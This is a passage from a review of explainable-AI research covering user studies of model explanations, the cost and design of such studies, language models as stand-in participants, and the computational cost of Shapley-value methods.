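### Explanations written by a language model

A fluent paragraph might help people more than highlighted words, which are a crude form of explanation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, using predictions and explanations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw the AI's prediction alone, or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, with 40 participants in each combination of task and explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

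The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People who read neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Extreme persuasion slowed people's decisions and worked less well, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues then separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Much of the extra agreement came from cases where it was wrong. Of the 80 people who saw only the prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 25 who saw neutral explanations, 18 who saw somewhat persuasive ones and 19 who saw extremely persuasive ones. These differences were not significant.

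This experiment could have missed a small benefit. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so even if explanations had raised agreement with it by five points whether it was right or wrong, accuracy would have risen by only two points. GPT-4o was also no longer current by the time the researchers finished collecting data. They had newer models write explanations from the same prompts and found nothing to suggest that people would respond differently, but they did not test those explanations on people.

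Fluent explanations may still help people understand a model. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and others in which a language model turned SHAP scores into short stories. People who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the scores, but were no more or less likely to agree with the model's decisions. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the model's output did not price apartments any better.

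### Measuring how much an explanation could add

A weak result is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to estimate the possible improvement.

The method uses a hypothetical ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how any piece of information relates to the right answer and always makes the best choice. R(information) is that decision-maker's average score when given the information. For a task such as spotting fake reviews, the method has three steps.

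1. Find how much the case itself could reveal, which is R(text) − R(nothing). If half the reviews are fake, someone who ignores the text can get 50% right. If the ideal reader gets 90%, the text is worth 40 points.
2. Find how much of that people already use. The researchers collect people's decisions made without explanations and give those decisions, instead of the text, to the ideal decision-maker. If this yields 60%, the room left for improvement is R(text) − R(people's decisions), or 30 points.
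3. Run an experiment and compare the gain with the room left. If explanations raise people's accuracy by nine points, they have delivered about a third of what was possible.

The second step uses the ideal decision-maker because people's decisions may contain information that their accuracy does not reflect. For example, people may call too many reviews genuine but usually be right when they call one fake.

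A program computes the usual kind of explanation, such as SHAP scores, from a loan application and the model's prediction. An ideal decision-maker, who could draw every conclusion from those two things, would therefore learn nothing from the explanation. Explanations can help only because real people miss things. For instance, an explanation might direct a loan officer to a debt figure she had overlooked.

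Guo and colleagues applied the method to the fake hotel reviews in the table above, using data from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). People were poor at spotting fake reviews, and their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of what could be learned from the text. All the explanations improved accuracy over the AI's prediction alone. Highlighting the words most important to the model added 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing two similar reviews added 8 (4 to 11).

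Highlighting random words added 7 points (3 to 10), so most of the benefit may have been a placebo effect. The AI was right 87% of the time, so by the formula above, a nine- or ten-point rise in agreement, whether the AI was right or wrong, would have been enough to add 7 points. The real highlights may have been slightly better than the random ones, but the intervals overlap considerably.

They also reanalysed the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment. That would be valuable, since a pilot without explanations costs much less than a full experiment. But they already knew the results, and they tested the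 method on only two old experiments.

The estimated ceiling could also change if the researchers grouped the reviews differently. Every review is different, so an ideal reader who had seen all the answers could memorise them. To prevent this, the researchers group similar reviews together and check the results on reviews they had held back. For the hotel reviews, they also had to reconstruct the explanations, because the dataset did not include the ones people had seen.

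### The pooled results

The largest summary of this research, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 370 results from 74 studies. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes its findings and reanalyses its data. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

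Berger and colleagues found that most participants had not been given a chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' decisions were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback.

Berger and colleagues measured the difference in performance between a person and an AI working together and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. The difference was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) when people had explanations but no feedback, and +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) when they had both. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the outcomes which explanations to believe.

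The evidence for this is thin. The positive figure rests on 24 results from at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues accounted for several such differences, one at a time, and the direction of the result did not change. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

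Their measure also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. In the hotel-review study, explanations improved people's decisions, but people working with the AI still scored below the AI alone, so the result would count as negative. The measure can also overstate the benefit of explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, and people working with the AI did better than either alone, with or without explanations. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback, and their explanations did not improve accuracy.

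Even if the theory is right, many workplaces could not use it. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable.

Results are more favourable for outcomes other than decisions, but mostly when people report those outcomes themselves. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on trust and on how well people did in tests of understanding. They also found that explanations did not make systems seem fairer.

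### Why the average effect is weak

There are at least four possible reasons for these results, and they call for different remedies.

Explanations may fail to help because they are poor. Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement when a person, rather than LIME, chose which text to highlight, but that person was trying to pick convincing phrases, and a convincing case for a wrong answer does harm. Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation aids a decision only if it lets people verify the AI's answer, because even a general statement that the AI is unreliable could prompt people to use their own knowledge. To test the quality of explanations, researchers would need to compare good ones with placebos on a task where people have plenty of room to improve. The hotel-review task comes closest, and real highlights beat random ones there by only three points.

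The tasks may be unsuitable. When an AI is far more accurate than the people using it, they do best by copying it unless an explanation helps them find its few mistakes. Most of the participants were also laypeople judging cases from a screen. By contrast, a loan officer might know that an applicant has just repaid a loan. If an explanation showed her that the model had relied on the old debt, she would know to overrule it. Experiments could test this by giving some people a relevant fact that the AI does not have. If unsuitable tasks are the problem, explanations should help those people most.

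People may not read AI explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not follow the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

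Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, so they were not simply careless. The hidden instruction also appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, which gave them little reason to read on. People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. Skipping an explanation that seems unlikely to change the decision may be sensible, but then nobody catches the errors that a person and the AI share.

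The apartment experiments provide some evidence that getting people to pay attention is not enough to make explanations useful. Warning people about the odd apartments removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula but did not turn it into an advantage. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others in which methods that forced people to think, such as making them decide before seeing the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People liked these methods less.

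Finally, explanations may have nothing useful to add. This best explains the results for beer and book reviews, where people were already accurate and the explanations repeated what they could see. It does not explain the results for hotel reviews, where people with explanations were still much less accurate than the text allowed. Guo and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a simulated audit, in which a language model had to tell whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Features from a sparse autoencoder contained nearly all the information needed, but showing the top five improved the simulated auditor's accuracy by only four percentage points. The result is weak evidence about human auditors because no people took part, but it shows that a user can fail to find the answer in an explanation that contains it.

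Researchers could distinguish between most of these accounts with one experiment. They would first measure how well people do without explanations, then choose some tasks with a lot of room for improvement and some with little. They would randomly assign people to real explanations, placebos or none, with and without feedback, and score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. If real explanations beat placebos only on the tasks with a lot of room for improvement, the earlier failures were mostly due to the choice of task. If placebos did equally well on all tasks, the problem would be the explanations or how people read them, and recording how long people spent on each explanation would help to tell which.

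## Whether cheaper tests can replace real users

An experiment of that kind would take hundreds of people, because explanations usually change accuracy by only a few points and small effects are hard to detect.

### What a real test costs

Suppose the lender wants to know whether explanations raise its officers' accuracy from 70% to 75%. One group sees the model's prediction, and another sees the prediction with an explanation. The lender accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of judgements it needs from each group is

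n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and the middle term measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many judgements.

If each officer judged 25 loans, 50 officers per group would be enough only if all the judgements were independent, as the formula assumes. But a careful officer tends to be right more often on all 25. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so each group needs about 2,750 judgements from 110 officers. A third group with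 placebo explanations brings the total to 330 officers.

A lender interested only in large benefits could test far fewer officers. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 independent judgements per group, or 26 officers after the same correction.

Testing with laypeople is fairly cheap. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) paid online participants $10.20 an hour in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, and at that rate half-hour sessions with 330 people would cost about $1,700. Specialists are much harder to recruit. The same study kept results from 320 laypeople but recruited only 11 machine-learning experts, and few hospitals could release 330 radiologists for a test of that size.

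Laypeople can't always replace specialists. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of a model that recognises bullmastiffs. People who know little about dogs may give a high rating to an explanation that highlights features any dog has, when it should highlight what distinguishes a bullmastiff.

Experiments on people may also need approval from an ethics board. The study in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had this approval, although it only asked people to compare explanations and predict a simulated agent's next move.

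Researchers have little professional reason to take all this on, since the main machine-learning conferences accept most explainability papers without a user study.

Many studies use convenient substitutes for real tasks and users. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) classified 69% of the studies it reviewed as tests of a new concept and only 7% as work on a particular application. The concept tests mostly used simplified, fictional tasks, and researchers commonly recruited people from online panels to stand in for the real users.

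### Scores computed without people

The cheapest substitute is functional evaluation, and deletion is one of its best-known forms. For a saliency map, it works as follows.

1. Rank the pixels by the importance the map gives them.
2. Remove the most important few per cent, for example by painting them grey, and run the model again.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left, recording the model's confidence in its original answer each time.
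4. Average the recorded values. A low average is good, because it means that confidence fell soon after the supposedly important pixels had gone.

The lender could do something similar by replacing a feature with its average value. The average applicant owes £8,000 and has spent six years in their job. Under the readable formula described earlier, replacing the refused applicant's debt with the average raises her score from 0.30 to 0.62, while replacing her years of employment raises it only to 0.38. A refusal letter that gave her short time in the job as the main reason would fail this test, so the lender could rule it out without testing it on readers.

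Deletion creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with grey patches is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's confidence may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Tables have the same problem. If the lender's model also used age, replacing one feature at a time could produce an 18-year-old with six years in her job. Researchers can blur the pixels or have another network fill the gap with realistic content, but the result then depends partly on which method they choose.

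Even a perfect deletion score would measure only how faithful an explanation is to the model, not how useful it is. Few studies have checked whether any computed score predicts how much an explanation helps people.

Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores, which measure how well a saliency map overlaps with a box a person drew around the object. They did not test deletion. Participants saw a picture, the AI's label and its confidence, usually with a visual explanation, and decided whether the label was right. For Grad-CAM maps of everyday objects, the correlations between the scores and people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22, so each score accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For dog breeds, and for the other saliency method they tested, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

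Those figures probably understate the relationship. Going by the study's totals, only about two people judged each picture with each kind of explanation, so a picture's measured accuracy depended mostly on chance. Such random error pushes correlations towards zero. The correlations also exclude pictures the AI labelled incorrectly, where an explanation could have exposed the mistake.

The same study also compared whole methods, and this comparison is more telling. One group saw maps from a program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture and uses no information from the classifier. These maps explain nothing about the AI, but they should do well on localisation scores because the program is designed to find the object. On ordinary photographs of everyday objects, these maps improved accuracy about as much as the real saliency maps did.

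Two other papers compared computed scores with experiments on people and reached a similar conclusion. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) and *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) both found that the scores did not rank methods consistently or reflect how useful the explanations were to people. Their experiments were so similar that the two papers should probably not count as independent evidence.

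### Proxy tasks and satisfaction ratings

Proxy tasks at least involve people, but there is evidence against relying on them. The best-known is *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran a proxy version and a real version of one task, using the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients.

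In the proxy version, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the real version, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation and 65 also saw explanations. For half the session, those 65 saw four pictures of meals the AI classed as similar, and for the other half they saw a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

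| | Proxy task | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| More trusted | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% with similar meals, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar meals, 48% with ingredients |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have wrongly concluded that, when making the real decision, people preferred explanations showing similar meals and caught errors equally well with both kinds of explanation. Satisfaction ratings from the real task would also have misled the designer, because people preferred the ingredient lists but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them.

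The likely reason is that people have to read an explanation to predict an AI's decision from it, but someone judging a meal can just accept the recommendation. People found the ingredient lists more demanding in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that in the real task people avoided this effort by following the AI, and perhaps thought it more competent because its explanations looked more demanding.

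They also watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made these people read them, so even a standard way of observing users can change how they behave.

The experiment does not show that proxy tasks are always misleading. It covered one decision and two kinds of explanation, and the two versions agreed on overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either version. Buçinca and colleagues did repeat both experiments and got the same main results.

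Another of their findings shows why the sample-size correction matters. People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.02). The reported statistics imply that the analysis treated every answer as independent. If ρ were 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12.

Proxy studies can also have the recruitment problems they are meant to avoid. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relied on 28 student volunteers, most of whom frequently used language models in their work.

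### Language models as stand-in participants

Some researchers now replace human participants with language models. The model reads the instructions and the explanation, then answers as a person would. Running it hundreds of times costs little and needs no recruitment.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated an experiment comparing counterfactual and causal explanations, with seven language models in place of the human participants. The participants had rated how helpful each explanation was, predicted an AI's output and said how confident they were. Some cases concerned a familiar subject (whether a driver was over the alcohol limit) and others an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical was safe). The best two models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. If each match were a coin toss, a model would get six or more about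 a quarter of the time, so one or two of the seven would probably do so. The models did best at prediction and worst on confidence.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a larger and more recent test, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies for 14 language models. They measured how well the models' results matched the human ones on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement).

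| What the explanations were for | What the models had to reproduce | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending films | Ranking of six kinds of explanation | 0.76 |
| Teaching people a rule | Ranking of three conditions | 0.71 |
| Helping people rely on an AI appropriately | Ranking of three conditions | 0.67 |
| Helping people improve a model | Ranking of three conditions | 0.57 |
| Advising refused loan applicants | Greater willingness to follow plans that require less change | 0.51 |

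The overall average was 0.65, but guessing can also score fairly well when there are only three conditions to rank. Of the six possible orders, one matches the human ranking exactly and two others score 0.5, so a model that guessed would score at least 0.5 half the time. A score of 0.5 can also mean that the model ranked the wrong condition first. The models still did better than guessing. Across the three studies with three conditions, they matched the human order exactly in 18 of 42 attempts, compared with about seven expected by chance.

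The human rankings are uncertain as well. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% in the control group. By the formula above, reliably detecting the 2.2-point gap between the first two would take about 7,600 independent judgements per group. Kenny and colleagues treated the human order as fixed, so their margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

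A language model standing in for users can misestimate their scores and still rank two explanations correctly, as long as its two errors differ by less than the real gap between the scores. Suppose people score 75% with one explanation and 70% with another. A model that overestimates both by ten points still puts them in the right order. If it instead overestimates the better one by two points and the worse one by nine, it predicts 77% and 79% and reverses the order. Stand-ins are therefore most reliable when one explanation is much better than another, which is also when a small experiment on people would be enough.

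Running the model more often does not remove this kind of error. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses usually recovered about 93% of the pairwise orderings, but these were the orderings in the model's own full results, not in the human data.

Choosing a model is also difficult. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall agreement (0.88), ahead of the larger GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.5 (both 0.71). Two recent Claude models matched the human ranking exactly on reliance but had a correlation of −0.5 with it on improving a model. In a second reliance task, on text classification, the language models were so accurate without help that explanations could make little difference, and the researchers left it out of their main results.

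Studies outside explainable AI have found similar problems. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) ran simulated participants through 12 published experiments. Agreement on whether an effect existed tended to be either very good or very poor, and agreement on its size was limited. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), simulated answers also depend on the persona the model is given, the phrasing of the question and the order of the options. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the model's judgements.

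Language models can also judge texts instead of simulating participants. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that, for generated text in general, model judges agree with people better than older automatic scores do, but the correlations are still low to moderate and vary widely.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that language models' answers could diverge from people's when a small change in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This was true even of a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. They recommend checking language models against human answers in every new application, which would remove much of the saving.

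Attention may be an even greater problem for explanations. Spillner and colleagues found that many people skip them. A language model processes the whole prompt every time, so in this respect it is more like someone doing Buçinca's proxy task than someone making a real decision. Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to compare candidates and then, optionally, testing the most promising ones on people. They do not propose replacing user tests.

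### What cheap tests are good for

The best argument for cheap tests is that developers can use them to reject bad methods before paying participants. With 20 candidate methods and 110 people per test, a developer would need 2,200 people to test every method but only 220 to test the best two. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) calls for low-cost tests for a similar reason, after describing user studies that took a lot of time.

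Screening also makes the later experiment easier to interpret. For example, if a saliency map improved people's decisions despite having failed Adebayo's weight-randomisation test, the benefit would probably be a placebo effect.

This works only if failing the test is a good reason to reject the method. Failing the weight-randomisation test is a good reason for anyone who needs a faithful explanation. A low localisation score is not, because a faithful map can score poorly, as in Rudin's X-ray example. Low ratings from a language model are a good reason only if someone has shown that its ratings match those of the intended users on similar explanations.

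Passing a computed test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a faithful explanation's usefulness depends on what the reader knows and does, which computed scores cannot measure.

### What an adequate user test contains

A method that passes the screening still needs a test that could show it is useless. Pičulin and colleagues found that most existing user studies lacked at least some of what such a test requires. For the lender, an adequate test would have six elements.

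- The intended users. Loan officers should take part if the explanations are for loan officers. Results from students or online workers are useful for finding confusing wording, but the lender should not assume that they apply to its staff.
- The real task. Officers should decide whether to approve applications, with their usual information and time limits, and should be free to ignore the explanation. Using past loans lets the lender check the answers without putting applicants at risk, although it knows the outcomes only of loans it approved.
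- A no-explanation baseline. This group should still see the AI's confidence scores if the lender plans to show them.
- A placebo explanation. Attributions from a different application would work, because they take as long to read as the real ones.
- Cases where the AI is wrong. The lender should include enough of these to analyse separately. If the model is wrong on five of the 25 loans, 110 officers make 550 judgements of its errors in each group. That is enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, which takes about 460 judgements after correcting for repeated answers, but not a rise to 55%.
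- Preregistration. Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their main measure, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis. Someone who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the explanations do nothing.

Each officer could also see real explanations for some loans and none for others, similar to how Buçinca compared two kinds of explanation. Comparing each officer's own judgments with and without explanations usually takes fewer participants, which helps when they are specialists. But what officers learn from the explanations may change how they judge the loans without them, so the researchers should vary the order.

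## The cost of computing explanations as inputs and models grow

Producing an explanation for the loan applicant takes a moment, because the model has three inputs and runs quickly. A contract or a medical record can have thousands of words, and a large language model needs far more computing for every output. The total computing required is roughly the number of times the explanation method runs the model multiplied by the computing needed for each run, and both can grow.

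### Shapley values for the loan

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for the applicant and its average score.

The lender first needs a score for every set of features it might know about her. Each one is the model's average output when those features have her values and the rest are unknown. With I for income, D for debt and Y for years employed, the scores are:

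| Known | None | I | D | Y | I, D | I, Y | D, Y | I, D, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The Shapley value of a feature i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs through every set that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score for that set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of revealing the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the other features, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. So:

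- Income: ⅓(0.72 − 0.60) + ⅙(0.42 − 0.30) + ⅙(0.66 − 0.54) + ⅓(0.30 − 0.24) = +0.10
- Debt: ⅓(0.30 − 0.60) + ⅙(0.42 − 0.72) + ⅙(0.24 − 0.54) + ⅓(0.30 − 0.66) = −0.32
- Years employed: ⅓(0.54 − 0.60) + ⅙(0.66 − 0.72) + ⅙(0.24 − 0.30) + ⅓(0.30 − 0.42) = −0.08

The averaging matters because a feature's effect can depend on which other features are known. Learning the applicant's income raises her score by 0.12 if her debt or years of employment are unknown, but by only 0.06 if both are known. The model subtracts an extra 0.06 for her particular combination of all three values, which lowers each feature's Shapley value by a third of that amount.

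This calculation used all eight scores in the table. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so n features need 2ⁿ scores. Twenty features need about a million scores, and a hundred need about 10³⁰. A computer that produced a billion scores a second would take about 40 trillion years to handle a hundred features. Each score is also an average, so the lender may have to run the model many times to get one, filling in the unknown features from other applicants' records.

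### Sampling and KernelSHAP

The simplest shortcut is to average over a random sample of the orders. In the loan example, income adds 0.12 in four of the six orders and 0.06 in the other two. An average of 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of 0.10 by about 0.003, and halving that error would take four times as many orders. For a model with a hundred features, 100 random orders require about 10,000 scores, which is feasible for most models. The drawback for the lender is that a second run would produce slightly different attributions.

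KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, estimates all the attributions together. It scores a sample of feature sets and looks for the attributions whose sums come closest to those scores. The sums cannot match every score. For example, the attributions for income and debt add up to −0.22, but knowing those two features changes the applicant's score by −0.18. KernelSHAP therefore gives some sets more weight than others, and Lundberg and Lee proved which weights make the best-fitting attributions equal the Shapley values. With a hundred features, the sets containing a single feature together count about 25 times as much as the sets containing fifty.

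Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations of the model than random orders for similar accuracy, but they compared the methods on only two decision trees. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found the reverse on three datasets with between 12 and 96 features. To reach the same accuracy, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations for each prediction, while random orders needed 300 to 1,000. An improved version of KernelSHAP needed 250 to 1,000, and an improved version of random orders needed 200 to 500. Neither method always needs fewer evaluations, but both are manageable with a hundred features.

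### TreeSHAP

A method designed for one type of model can be much faster. TreeSHAP works on decision trees, which ask a series of questions about the input, and on models that add up the outputs of many trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes how a program can avoid examining the feature sets one at a time. As it moves down a tree, it keeps track of what proportion of all the sets would reach each branch. This reduces the number of steps from about T × L × 2ᴹ to about T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the most leaves (end points) in any tree, M the number of features and D the greatest depth. For 1,000 trees of depth ten with 100 features, the number of steps falls from about 10³⁶ to about 100 million. TreeSHAP explained a prediction from a model of that size in 0.08 seconds.

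TreeSHAP uses no random sampling, but its scores rest on a simplification. When a tree splits on a feature whose value is unknown, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Suppose a tree first splits on whether income is low, which is true of half of all borrowers but 80% of those with large debts. If an applicant is known to have a large debt but her income is unknown, TreeSHAP still weights the two branches equally instead of 80 to 20. TreeSHAP is fast because it solves an easier problem than the one it was meant to solve, which *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) showed is too hard for any fast exact method under standard assumptions.

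### Learned explainers

FastSHAP trains a second neural network to produce the attributions. During training, the program picks an example and a random set of its features, and compares the sum of those features' attributions with the change in the model's output when the features become known. It then adjusts the second network to reduce the difference. This training doesn't require computing true Shapley values, and the trained network explains an input in one pass.

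Jethani and colleagues timed the method on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

| Time in minutes | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,090 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Going by these times, training FastSHAP takes less time than using KernelSHAP once there are about 1,500 CIFAR-10 images or 135 Imagenette images to explain. A bank that explains every decision would soon make up the training time, but a researcher studying a few puzzling cases might not. The bank would also have to train a new explainer whenever it changed its model.

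The explainer's accuracy is harder to establish. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues compared its output with scores from KernelSHAP run to convergence. Computing the true values for photographs would have taken too long, so they used a deletion test and its reverse, which keeps only the highest-ranked regions. FastSHAP did best on deletion, but a version of KernelSHAP did better on the reverse. A learned explainer can also be wrong about an unusual input without any visible sign of error, and unusual inputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

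Grad-CAM's run times show that the heavy computation is specific to Shapley values rather than common to all explanation methods. Grad-CAM needs no sampling, and on Imagenette it did almost as well as FastSHAP on the deletion test. But its scores lack the guarantees that Lundberg and Lee proved for exact Shapley values.

### Grouping the inputs

For all of these image explanations, the researchers also took the shortcut of dividing each 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of squares, which reduced the number of features to score from about 50,000 to 196. An explanation at this resolution can mark a dog's head but not the outline of its ear.

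The same approach works for text. Suppose a language model takes one second to process a 2,000-word contract. Averaging over 100 random orders of the words would take about 200,000 runs, or more than two days. If a lawyer divided the contract into 20 sections, 100 orders would take about half an hour. Exact Shapley values for the sections would take about 12 days, since 20 sections have about a million subsets. If the model took ten times as long to run, all of these times would be ten times as long.

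Grouping can hide sentences that affect the output. If one sentence in a section raises the output by 0.2 and the next lowers it by 0.2, the section may score zero and look irrelevant. The lawyer can split the highest-scoring sections into sentences and run the method again, but she would have no reason to split that one. The results also depend on where someone chooses to draw the section boundaries.

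### When exact Shapley values are feasible

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. No known method solves NP-hard or #P-hard problems within such a limit in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that whether exact Shapley values are tractable to compute depends on the model and on what the lender assumes about the data. The most convenient assumption is that the features are independent, so that an applicant's debt reveals nothing about her income. Exact Shapley values are then tractable for exactly those models whose average output is tractable. These include linear models, decision trees and sums of trees, but not neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions.

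Explaining a linear model's prediction takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. The lender's readable formula adds 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns £30,000, so the refused applicant's income of £40,000 contributes 0.01 × (40 − 30) = +0.10. The formula subtracts 0.02 for every £1,000 of debt, and the average debt is £8,000, so her debt of £24,000 contributes −0.02 × (24 − 8) = −0.32. A linear model with a thousand features would need only a thousand such calculations.

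Surprisingly, exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute even for logistic regression, a widely used model that computes a linear sum and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. The curve alone causes the difficulty. A lender could avoid the difficulty by explaining the sum instead, but the attributions would not add up to the probability that the applicant sees.

When features aren't independent, computing explanations is intractable in almost every case. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that the problem is NP-hard even for a model that returns the value of one feature, with one of the simplest ways to represent related features. They also found that it is #P-hard when the training records are used to describe how features go together, although a computer can find a model's average output over those records in a single pass.

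Income and debt are related in real life, so the lender has to choose between exact scores that assume they are independent and approximate scores based on a more realistic assumption. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) takes the second approach, extending KernelSHAP with estimates of how the features vary together.

### Other questions, other costs

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) did a similar analysis for explanations other than Shapley values. These included the counterfactual that changes the fewest features and the sufficient reason, a set of features whose values determine the decision whatever values the other features take.

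Suppose the lender offers this loan only to people who earn less than £60,000. Under the readable formula, any eligible applicant with £24,000 of debt and two years in work would score below 0.50, whatever their income, so those two facts are a sufficient reason for refusing the applicant. Her debt alone is not sufficient, because someone with the same debt and a long career could be approved.

Barceló and colleagues compared three types of model, all with yes-or-no features and outputs. The abbreviations below stand for standard classes of hard problems.

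| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard (NP) |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard (coNP) |
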